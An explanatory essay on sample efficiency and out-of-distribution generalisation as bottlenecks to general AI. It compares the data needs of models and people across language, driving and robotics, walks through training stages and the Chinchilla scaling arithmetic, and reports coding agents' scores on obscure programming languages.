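# Sample efficiency and out-of-distribution generalisation as bottlenecks to general AI, and what each implies for forecasts

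## What the two bottlenecks are and where they arise in training

Sample efficiency measures how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is performance on tasks unlike those in the learner's training distribution, which is the range of situations its training data covers and how often each occurs. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and coding agents, often do worse than people on both. Training sets a model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, by running far more text through the model than anyone could read in a lifetime. The model's skill can then drop on tasks unlike those the text covered. Some researchers expect one or both weaknesses to delay general AI, roughly a machine that can learn and do the intellectual work people do. Others expect more data and computation to make up for them.

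### Two measurements on one card game

Suppose a person and a model both take up an unfamiliar card game. In each round everyone plays one card, and the highest card of the opening suit wins unless someone plays a spade, in which case the highest spade wins. Someone who already plays whist needs the rules and a few hands. A model that starts from random weights has to work out from wins and losses that suits matter at all, and may need tens of thousands of hands.

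Sample efficiency measures that difference. If P is the range of practice hands and E(P, n) is the learner's average error on fresh hands from P after n hands of practice, then N(ε) is the smallest n at which E(P, n) drops to a target error ε or below. A lower N(ε) means higher sample efficiency. N(ε) depends on the target, since two learners can need the same number of hands to reach beginner level but very different numbers to reach expert level. It also depends on the learner's prior, meaning what it knew or assumed before the first hand.

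Results from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, show how much the prior matters. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) compares a conventional game-learning system trained from scratch with a small language model already trained on general text. The conventional system needed more than 38,000 games to reach its best average over any stretch of 6,400 games, which was 6.39 points out of 25. The language model trained on 160 games and averaged 12.3 in one version of the test and 8.3 in a harder one. It was over two hundred times more efficient if only Hanabi games are counted, but far less efficient if the count includes the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) it had processed beforehand. Both counts are legitimate, and people who argue about sample efficiency often mean different ones.

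People also bring strong priors to new games. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median participant solved nine of ten unfamiliar games with at most ten lives. A purpose-built program that reasoned about which moves would be most informative solved all ten, so a machine can learn with human-like efficiency, at least in small worlds. General-purpose language models have done less well on some tests of this kind. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) used a game in which the player sees a few numbers that fit a hidden concept and judges which others fit. People's answers were about as close to those of a statistical model of ideal reasoning after one number as after four. OpenAI's GPT came comparably close only after four.

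If all the practice hands in the card game had spades as trumps, the test hands might instead have hearts as trumps, or a rule that the lowest card wins. We call this new range of hands Q. OOD generalisation concerns E(Q, n), the error on Q after n hands of practice on P alone. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists two common ways to report it, the score on Q and the gap between the scores on P and Q. The gap can make a bad player look good, because someone who plays both versions equally badly has a gap of zero.

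More practice of the same kind generally lowers E(P, n) but may do nothing for E(Q, n). A card player who has learned "spades win" instead of "trumps win" will still lose when hearts are trumps, even after a million hands with spades as trumps. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a similar test. During training, particular tokens always filled particular roles in a rule, and at test time the researchers reversed the assignments. Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those trained on a larger vocabulary passed despite the same bias in their training data, so more varied data helped where repetition could not.

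There is a theorem behind this. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a set of programming tests in deliberately obscure languages, traces the theory of OOD generalisation to work by Shai Ben-David and colleagues from 2010. Their bound, for any given model, is

E(Q) ≤ E(P) + ½d(P, Q) + λ

where d(P, Q) measures how far apart the two distributions are, and λ is the combined error on P and Q of the best single model for both. Extra examples from P can shrink only the E(P) term. To shrink the distance term, someone has to widen the training data until P looks more like Q.

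It is hard to know what the training distribution P contains when a large language model has been trained on much of the web. If a model picks up an obscure card game in three hands, the rulebook may have been in its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then testing it on stories with typos. Drops in performance under distribution shift are nonetheless well documented. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) cites WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts, on which models trained in one domain scored substantially lower in others.

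The two properties overlap, since a card player who carries over more from old games needs fewer hands to learn a new one. François Chollet designed his ARC-AGI tests, first published in 2019, to combine the two by scoring how efficiently a system acquires skills on unfamiliar puzzles. Researchers disagree about whether poor sample efficiency and poor generalisation are a single weakness. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regards poor generalisation as the fundamental one.

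### From raw text to a working model

Either weakness could arise at several stages of training. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published the data and settings for every stage. The amounts below come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Amount in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
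| Collection and filtering | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | A weighted mix of cleaned documents | 252.6 billion web documents, cut to 9.7 billion |
| Tokenisation | Cleaned text | Sequences of numbered tokens | 5.9 trillion tokens in the final mix |
| Pre-training | The token mix and random weights | A base model that continues text | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Narrower, higher-quality text | A base model stronger in chosen skills | 100 billion tokens |
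| Post-training | Demonstrations, preferences, problems with a scoring method | A model that answers and reasons | About 2.27 million demonstrations, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 problems |
| Use | A prompt | An answer, with the weights unchanged | Up to about 65,000 tokens at a time |

**Collection and filtering.** The Olmo team filtered out spam, very short pages and anything not in English, then removed duplicates. Classifiers sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 quality grades. To choose proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a formula to their scores and picked the mixture with the best predicted result, which was heavy on science and software. The team also repeated the best pages up to seven times. These choices largely fix the training distribution. For example, if the only good page on a card game is in Hungarian, the filters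 remove it and the game drops out of the training data. In *More learning, less data*, Albert Gu, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that people have to prepare data so carefully because models learn from it inefficiently.

**Tokenisation.** A tokeniser cuts text into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with a number, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. Depending on the list, "10♠" might be one token or several, which could make it easier or harder for the model to learn that it shares a rank with "10♥". Developers often reuse an existing tokeniser. Olmo 3 uses one derived from an OpenAI tokeniser. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, states that the team's own tokenisers had given some improvement, but that the team chose an OpenAI one with about 200,000 entries because it worked with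 existing tools.

**Pre-training.** At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the weights to lower that average. Knowing grammar, facts and a fair amount about card games helps with prediction, so the model learns them. Training the base model took over 90% of the computation for Olmo 3. Microsoft trained its model on 30 trillion tokens at this stage, about five times as many as Olmo 3 used. The resulting model can continue a document but has no settled way of answering a question or working through a long task.

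**Mid-training** keeps the pre-training objective but changes the data. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no agreed definition and reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it partly by size: it uses less data than pre-training but more than the final stages, with specialised material mixed into general text. The amount varies widely. Olmo 3's mid-training data came to under 2% of its pre-training data, and Microsoft's to about 12%. The Olmo stage raised the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8 and its coding score from 19.8 to 31.9. Some of the added data was synthetic problems modelled on the training questions of a benchmark that counts towards the mathematics score, so the gain in mathematics reflects both new skill and practice at the kind of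 question on the test.

Post-training for Olmo 3's reasoning models had three steps. The models first imitated worked answers. They then trained on pairs of answers, one from a strong model and one from a much weaker model, to favour the better answer. The third step was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem, a checker or a judging model scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, so if every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. On the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics contest, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% after imitation, 70.7% after the preference step, 72.5% after RL and 78.1% after a longer RL run.

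A model in use can learn from its prompt, which is called in-context learning. If someone pastes in the rules of a card game and three sample hands, the model may play tolerably at once. Its weights do not change, so the lesson is lost when the conversation ends unless somebody keeps the text. A model can therefore learn quickly from a prompt but slowly in training, and it learns quickly from prompts because it was trained on trillions of tokens. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, specifically discusses learning in training. He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and thinks developers have mostly widened and improved the training distribution.

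### Five camps, and where their borders blur

People who work on one part of this pipeline tend to think their part matters most. Raffel (2025) sorts them into five groups in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*. The architecture camp takes the data as given and looks for better networks and training methods. The pre-training data camp thinks capability comes mainly from better text. The post-training camp believes it can make a good model out of almost any base. Engineers want bigger training runs and better use of hardware. Context engineers take the finished model as fixed and change only what goes into the prompt.

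Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, presents these camps as caricatures and cites no survey to support them. They are still useful for reading the debate, because people often place the bottleneck near their own work. Gu, who designs architectures, suspects that a better architecture, objective or learning algorithm could close the gap with people. Neither tokenisation nor mid-training has its own camp.

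Raffel doubts that development divides this way. Which pages to filter out of pre-training may depend on what post-training is meant to bring out, and some optimisers may tolerate noisy data better than others. Recent models support this doubt. The Olmo team saved question-and-answer and chat data for stages after pre-training, whereas NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token pre-training run that already included data in the style of post-training demonstrations. In AI Engineer's *The Base Model is Dead* (2026), the write-up of a conference talk, Varun Singh of the model developer Arcee AI argues that the stage names are now less informative than a simpler division between learning from supplied text and learning by RL.

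This complicates attributing gains to particular training stages. If one laboratory puts a set of worked problems into pre-training and another puts the same set into mid-training, they will credit the same gain to different stages. A fair comparison has to vary either the stage or the data while holding the other fixed, and published results seldom do this cleanly.

### General AI and the forecast

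Forecasters use different thresholds for general AI. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives a typical definition, which is a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems as a human does, at a human level of competence. A system that performs every common office task but needs a new data-collection campaign for each uncommon one falls short of this definition because it doesn't learn as a human does. The post lists data efficiency and generalisation as separate unsolved problems and says language models have made no progress on either, which is hard to reconcile with the Hanabi result.

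A learning bottleneck could delay general AI because much skilled work leaves few examples. A company's internal software has one codebase, and a new laboratory technique may have a dozen practitioners. If a model's sample efficiency is low, people have to create the missing examples. Patel estimates that models use close to a million times as much data as people, and that teaching them each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts writing sample answers and marking schemes. A model trained on these examples may still fail when the job changes if its OOD generalisation is poor.

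Patel also gives reasons why the delay might be short. Developers can bring common tasks into the training distribution and spread the cost of inefficient training over billions of uses. Laboratories also hope to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a more efficient way for models to learn.

How much weight to give each side depends on which weakness limits progress most, which stage of training can relieve it, and how far the answers move the dates for automated AI research and for automation in the rest of the economy. If better data is enough, the dates depend largely on spending and on how fast people and machines can produce that data. If the remedy is a learning method that nobody has yet found, the dates depend on when someone discovers it, and past spending is a poor guide to that.

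## How much more data models need than people, and why

The data gap is the ratio of the data a model needs to the data a person needs to reach the same skill. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates the gap at close to a million for language and in the thousands for driving. Samuel Knoche argues in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, such as setting an experienced person against a network that starts from random weights. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, replied in the comments that brains can do things no existing algorithm can, even when both get the same data.

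### Words heard and read

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over eighteen years, at sixteen waking hours a day, that comes to about 105,000 hours and 210 million words. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio of a model's tokens to a person's words is about 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens, 500,000 at 100 trillion, and a million at 200 trillion. A word averages slightly more than one token, which changes the ratio little. The assumed hourly rate matters more. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, puts a child's input at between 100,000 and 1 million words a month. Over eighteen years, the upper rate gives 216 million words, close to Patel's figure. The lower rate gives only 22 million, which would make the ratio about ten times larger.

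These ratios compare the total amount each learner took in, not the amount each needed for a given skill. A frontier model also learns chemistry, case law and dozens of programming languages, which nobody could learn in full from 200 million words. The ratio is smaller for a single skill. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tracks Pythia, a family of small open models, on a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The 160-million-parameter model rose from chance to 74% over about 300 billion tokens, or 230 billion words. That is 2,300 times the 100 million words a child has encountered by age 13.

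Models can also learn some grammar from about as many words as a child hears. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech, and tested them on four rules of English for which children hear very few direct examples. Under one rule, a speaker turns "the man who did read the book will leave" into a question by moving "will" to the front rather than "did", although "did" comes first. Sentences that reveal this rule make up less than 0.1% of speech to children, yet children apply it consistently from about four and a half. The neural models scored above chance on the four rules after 10 million words but then improved more slowly than children do. Building in learning preferences modelled on human cognition improved their grammar in general but did not consistently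 help with these rules. The researchers caution that children and models are tested too differently for an exact comparison.

Frank's study of vocabulary suggests why children pull ahead. He used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to

(age)^κ

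If every hour of talk counted equally, κ would be 1 and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. The fitted values ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than a thousand. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard in total, and the models' equivalent of κ stayed near 1.

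Children get better at learning words as they go, but models at this scale do not. The study can't establish why, because children's memory and processing speed mature over the same years in which they learn how their language works, and parents' reports also reflect a toddler's growing ability to speak at all.

### Driving and robot control

A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes models that the driverless-car company Waymo trained on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, about 22,000 times as much.

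Patel says that even if all 16 years of a teenager's physical experience count as training data, self-driving systems have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Whether that is right depends on the dataset. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours, and the Waymo dataset is only about five times larger. The ratio is higher for fleet mileage. Waymo (2026) had counted 270 million driverless miles by September, which at the dataset's average speed of 12.5 miles an hour is about 230 times a teenager's waking life. Knoche gives 10 billion miles for Tesla's customers using its supervised self-driving software, which at 30 miles an hour would be about 3,600 times. Only the Tesla figure reaches Patel's range, and companies don't necessarily train on every mile their cars record.

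Driverless cars also need some of the extra data because they must be more reliable than a teenager with 20 hours of practice, who is still a beginner. They have to cope with situations that most drivers never meet. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company analyses tens of billions of simulated miles a week on top of the real ones, partly to find such situations.

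Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but robots still cannot perform complex, open-ended tasks. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) gives lower figures for individual systems: at least 1,000 to 10,000 hours for models that handle many tasks, and as few as 1,000 demonstrations for a model that handles one task in many settings.

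A robot model with that broad training may need very little to learn a new task. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) gave a pretrained model a single demonstration of a new task. They then froze the model and used reinforcement learning to train a small add-on network to correct its movements. In simulation, the method worked even where the model had succeeded less than 5% of the time after the demonstration alone. On a real two-armed robot, the success rate improved after about six hours of practice without human help. Tasks that required a new way of handling objects remained difficult.

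### Counting what people see

Patel's estimate of the data a person takes in rises to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens when it includes the senses as well as words. If a person takes in 100 billion tokens and a model trains on 100 trillion, the ratio falls to a thousand to one.

Counting visual input as data reverses the gap. In a 2024 lecture Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours. He concluded that a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much data as there is in the text used to train a large model. Knoche thinks LeCun's rate is about eight times too high. He uses 10 bits a second per fibre and allows for the overlap between the two eyes, which gives about 2.4 × 10^15 bits of visual input by age 12. A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, holds 1.6 × 10^14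 bits. By this count the child has had 15 times as much data as the model.

| What counts as data | Person | Model | Model's data ÷ person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, to adulthood | 210 million | 10 to 200 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 1 million |
| Words behind a grammar score | 100 million | 230 billion | 2,300 |
| Words and senses, as tokens | 100 billion | 100 trillion | 1,000 |
| Hours at the wheel | 20 | 447,000 | 22,000 |
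| All waking hours to age 16, against hours at the wheel | 93,000 | 447,000 | 5 |
| Bits from the eyes to age 12, against bits of text | 2.4 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 1/15 |

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, rejects this way of counting in the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) because most of what the eyes send is repetitive. Someone who sits at a desk for an hour receives billions of bits that differ little from one minute to the next. Gwern adds that an image can usually be reduced to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that fairly small models learn images easily.

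A more direct reply, from Byrnes, is that blind and deafblind people are about as smart and competent as anyone else except at tasks that depend on the missing sense. He estimates, without having double-checked the figure, that vision supplies over 99% of the brain's sensory data, and vision and hearing together over 99.5%. On his figures, a deafblind twelve-year-old has received at most 1.2 × 10^13 bits, so the model again uses more data, about 13 times as much. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch and the other senses might double the visual total, in which case the child would have received much more. Patel adds that deaf people who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words and still have full general intelligence.

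Patel, Byrnes and Gwern assert these facts about intelligence without measuring them. The evidence is firmer for language, since Yang and colleagues cite research showing that blind children acquire it without visual input. This is evidence against the volume of visual data as the explanation for why people need less data than models. It is weaker evidence against experience in general as the explanation, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and perceives the results of her actions through her other senses.

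Access to the things words refer to may matter more than the number of words. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes language models trained on transcripts of what individual children aged 6 to 36 months heard. The models improved acceptably on grammar as the amount of transcript data grew, but did less well on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text. A transcript leaves out whatever the child was looking at or holding when someone spoke. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on language models and linguistics, addresses the similar criticism that models get more words than children but poorer data.

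### What evolution and experience supply

Patel argues that children don't inherit a brain already trained by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, because the genome is too small to store the result. He puts its size at 3 gigabytes, but at two bits for each of its 3 billion base pairs it is closer to 0.75, which strengthens his point. Only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained network, so most of what an adult knows must have come from her own lifetime.

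But a small genome could specify a good way to learn. Patel suggests that evolution found the brain's equivalents of training settings and the loss function. Adam Marblestone, a guest on Patel's podcast, argues that the brain's advantage lies more in its reward functions than in its architecture. If so, built-in drives such as hunger and curiosity would steer a child towards useful experience. Video games provide some support for this. Knoche cites Agent57, a system with built-in rewards for novelty, which beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a widely used Atari benchmark. These included *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which points are so rare that systems without such rewards had mostly failed.

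Curiosity also lets children choose what to learn, which a model reading a fixed corpus cannot do. Gwern grants that well-chosen examples could in theory explain the whole gap, but he doubts that children choose well, since they will happily watch the same video hundreds of times.

People may also need less data because the brain has a better learning rule. Modern networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, and the brain probably does something else. Gwern and Knoche both report that researchers' more brain-like alternatives do no better than backpropagation, and often do worse. There could still be a better rule that nobody has found.

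Knoche's main explanation is that people have already learned a lot before they start a task. He describes a new driver as having two decades of pre-training and then a little fine-tuning. He gives the comparison between human players and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, as an example of an unfair one. AlphaStar learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then, by his estimate, played 13,300 years of games against itself. A person can become competitive in under a year, but starts out knowing what maps, armies and buildings are.

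In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this by removing familiar visual cues from a video game. People learned the game more slowly, even though the task had not changed. So people learn new games quickly partly because they already have relevant knowledge. The program in *Language and Experience* that learned new games as fast as people also supports this explanation, because it had built-in assumptions about games.

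Gwern lists several comparisons in which networks look about as efficient as brains when both get similar data. In one, researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with a network's. In another, researchers gave a language model a grammar book for a language it had never seen and tested whether it could translate. Gwern finds it puzzling that networks do well on such narrow tests but still need trillions of tokens of initial training.

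Patel says that models with broad pre-training still need a lot of training to learn further skills, which they shouldn't if prior knowledge explains the puzzle. A pretrained model needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, whereas an educated person doesn't. In reinforcement learning, the model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does it once or twice. Knoche replies that a model can use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once in its prompt.

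Both observations are correct. Prompts work well for teaching a model what a person could learn in an afternoon, but much less well for skills that take a person months. Frank's results are also evidence against prior knowledge being the complete explanation. His models had learned more English after 20 million words than after one million, but they did not learn new words any faster. A speedup may appear only with far more text, as skill at learning from prompts usually does.

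### Practising in imagination

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after each possible action. A system with one can practise inside it, so it needs fewer attempts in the real environment. Knoche thinks the brain does something similar, and that this is a large part of what language models lack.

EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, learns a world model and uses it to look ahead before each move. Its developers tested it on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each. Its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline, and it beat the baseline in 15 games. It did very badly in some others, such as *Private Eye*, where players must explore for a long time before getting any reward. It scored 100 there, against about 70,000 for people. Knoche attributes such failures to missing prior knowledge. A person who sees a door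 expects it to lead somewhere, whereas the system has to find this out by chance.

Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to simulate *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside its own simulation without any live play. It was the first system to learn from recordings alone how to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of successive decisions. It outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. The simulator learned most of what it would have learned from full records even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' mouse and keyboard actions.

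Byrnes thinks a comparison with people should count imagined practice as well as real experience. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, played 40 million games against itself. Even if later work showed that 100 real games were enough to learn the rules, and that the system could have simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. A person who replays yesterday's mistakes in her head takes in little else at the time, so her imagined practice and her real experience have to fit into the same waking hours.

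Both ways of counting are useful. A company that can record only a few hundred hours of some task cares about real examples, and a world model may greatly reduce the number it needs. If the question is whether a brain's learning algorithm is better, 40 million imagined games are evidence that it is. Knoche accepts that there is a trade-off and expects most future gains in sample efficiency to require more computation per example.

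Self-driving companies already use world models, so a lack of them can't explain why their systems need more driving experience than people. Waymo (2026) built its simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a large and varied collection of videos. The simulator can produce events the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo's system practises on billions of virtual miles but still needs far more real driving than a teenager does.

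### Would a brain-sized network close the gap?

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and a frontier model at about 5 trillion parameters. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to, but if it is roughly one, the brain is 20 times larger, and its size might explain why people learn from so little data.

We can test this against the Chinchilla scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to several hundred language models in 2022:

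L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The original fit gave a ≈ 0.34 and b ≈ 0.28.

Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D. Suppose a developer with a fixed budget makes the model 1% larger and uses 1% less data. The size term falls by about a × A/N^a per cent of a unit and the data term rises by b × B/D^b. At the best split the two changes cancel, so

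A/N^a = (b/a) × B/D^b

Now give this compute-optimal model infinitely many parameters. The size term disappears, and the developer can cut the data from D to some smaller amount D′ until the loss is back where it was:

B/D′^b = A/N^a + B/D^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b) ≈ 8.5

Even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the original data, so a 500,000-fold gap would shrink only to about 59,000-fold. On this basis, Patel says that making a model larger can cut the data it needs by a factor of only about 10, and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

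The result assumes a compute-optimal starting point. Developers often train a small model on far more data than that, because a small model is cheaper to run. If the model gets k times its optimal data, the data term shrinks by a factor of k^b while the size term stays the same. The possible saving becomes

D/D′ = (1 + (b/a) × k^b)^(1/b)

For k = 100, this is about 140. The extra data compensates for the small model's size, so a larger model could be trained without most of it.

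The right figure depends on the model. A common rule of thumb from the same research is about 20 tokens per parameter. Patel's frontier model, with 5 trillion parameters, would match that ratio if it trained on 100 trillion tokens, so his factor of 10 is fair. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, about 42 times the amount given by that rule, so its factor would be about 75. Making the network 20 times larger, rather than infinitely larger, would cut the data needed by a factor of 4.5 from the compute-optimal start and 45 from the start with 100 times the data.

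None of these savings closes a 500,000-fold gap. They matter more if sensory input counts as part of the data people learn from and the gap is only a thousandfold, because a 140-fold saving would then reduce it to about sevenfold.

Both 8.5 and 140 come from extrapolating the fit to models with infinitely many parameters, although the largest models used in the fit had about 16 billion. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024, and with their constants the two factors are about 7 and 180. The choice of starting point therefore changes the factor much more than the choice of constants does.

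Loss is also a flawed way to compare models and people. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people understand text far better. A person would probably never reach a frontier model's loss, however much they read. The formula shows how much less data a larger model would need to match a smaller one's predictions, but understanding might not follow the same curve.

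Evidence from brains is also mixed. Gwern points out that children can lose half the brain early in life and still develop surprisingly well, and that chimpanzees do well on some tests with less than a third of a human brain. If size made people efficient, these differences should matter more. Gwern's proposal nonetheless relies on size. He suggests that brains are enormous networks that learn in very large steps from small, varied and heavily filtered data, which makes them generalise well but remember few details. He thinks it is unlikely to be right.

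Knoche thinks model size matters most in driving, because the model has to fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters, several thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses. A model that can't grow has to rely on more data. Waymo's research only partly supports him. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for a given amount of training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The largest they trained had 118 million parameters, which would fit easily in Tesla's computer. They suspect that driving takes so much data partly because unusual situations come up so rarely. However, their models worked from a processed description of the road, and a system that also has to interpret camera images needs a larger model.

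### Byrnes's driving challenge

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all the data Waymo has collected, because the teenager also has years of earlier experience. He proposes a comparison in which any known general learning algorithm first spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then gets 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes says that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

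This avoids most of the objections to Patel's arithmetic. The machine gets sensory data, prior experience and as much imagined practice as it can fit in, so any remaining gap must come from evolution, size or the learning algorithm.

Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. He expects that version to need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer. Even at two hours a day, two years of driving is almost 1,500 hours, or about fifty times what Byrnes allows. Knoche accepts that some ideas are still missing, especially for training a world model whose knowledge carries over to new tasks while the system keeps learning.

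He objects more convincingly to the claim that somebody would have done it by now. A brain-sized driving model would not fit in a car, so a car company has little reason to build one. But such a model could meet the challenge by driving a car remotely from a data centre, or by driving in a simulator that the developers had kept out of its training. The lack of a demonstration is therefore some evidence for Byrnes, though weaker than if a well-funded team had tried and failed.

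The robot experiment by Kowshik and colleagues is a small version of the same test, in which a model gets broad training and then a few hours of practice. The model succeeded at tasks close to what it could already do and struggled when a task needed a new strategy. This fits Knoche's view that prior experience explains much of the gap, but it is also consistent with the missing ability that Byrnes describes.

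By the end of the exchange, Knoche and Byrnes were closer than their opening positions suggest. Both think that people learn partly by planning inside a world model, and that current language models lack this. Knoche expects the remaining pieces to look much like existing methods and to need more computation, while Byrnes expects an undiscovered algorithm that would need far less.

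## How models fare on unfamiliar tasks, and whether this is a separate problem

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel divided this into two questions: why models need so much more data than people, and why it is harder to teach a model what we mean, regardless of how much data there is. A senior researcher can show a student some code, talk through her thinking and expect the student to learn from it. But to train a model by reinforcement learning, developers have to build problems and a way to score each answer, and decide which problems to include.

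Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expect the student who practised less to have the better career. Models resemble the one who practised more, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate extra ones. Sutskever suspects that developers also choose training tasks that look like public benchmarks. That would explain why models score well on the benchmarks but still make odd mistakes at work, such as introducing a second bug while fixing the first, then bringing back the first while fixing the second.

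Part of his explanation is that people have a good value function, an internal estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A learner driver can tell at once that she took a corner badly, whereas in the simplest form of RL a model may take thousands of steps before it gets any score. A better value function would help with both of Patel's questions, since the learner would learn more from each attempt and depend less on other people's scoring. But Sutskever thinks it would only make training faster. He believes a deeper principle is missing and says he can't discuss it.

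His evidence for a deeper principle comes from mathematics and coding. Evolution may have prepared people to see and move about, which would explain why they learn to drive so quickly, but they also learn to program quickly, and evolution can't have prepared them for that. He concludes that people may have "just better machine learning, period". This leaves open how much programming relies on older abilities, such as language and planning, that evolution could have shaped.

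### Unfamiliar programming languages

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six coding agents (models that can edit files, run programs and read the results) on four of the obscure languages in EsoLang-Bench. In Brainfuck, for example, programs are written with only eight symbols, for operations such as moving a pointer and changing numbers in memory. The agents faced the same 80 short problems in each language, such as sorting a list of numbers. Models solve these problems almost perfectly in Python. The agents could run their code any number of times but could submit at most three answers to each problem, and an answer counted only if it passed six hidden tests.

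| Agent | Ordinary Python projects (SWE-Bench Verified) | Mean over four obscure languages | Brainfuck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.2% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% | 5.0% |

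The agents' scores are within seven points of each other on familiar code and 88 points apart on the obscure languages. This fits Sutskever's suspicion that benchmark scores hide differences in generalisation, but it also means poor generalisation is not a fixed property of language models.

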